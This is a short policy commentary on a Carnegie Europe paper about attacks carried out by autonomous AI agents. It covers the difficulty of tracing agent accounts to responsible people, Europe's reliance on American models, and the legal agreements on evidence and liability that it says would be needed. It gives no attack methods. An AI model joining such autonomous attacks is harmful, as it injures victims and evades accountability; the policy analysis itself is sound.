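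Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the research centre Carnegie Europe, argue that existing security frameworks are poorly suited to attacks by AI agents because they assume a human adversary, an identifiable operator and an attack that proceeds in sequence. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million accounts. Investigators who traced an action to one of those accounts would still have to find the person responsible.

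Csernatoni and Pawlak see a particular gap in Europe, which must deal with autonomous attacks while depending on American models. US export controls in June showed that one government could cut off access to those models by itself. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to monitor autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences and rely less on American models.

These measures would help Europe detect and resist attacks, but would not make a foreign company hand over its logs or compensate a European victim. Governments would need agreements on how quickly to notify victims abroad, how to share evidence and which country's courts hear a claim. Such agreements would work best for hosted models, whose providers can keep records of what each customer did. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on rented servers, the model's developer has no such records to share.
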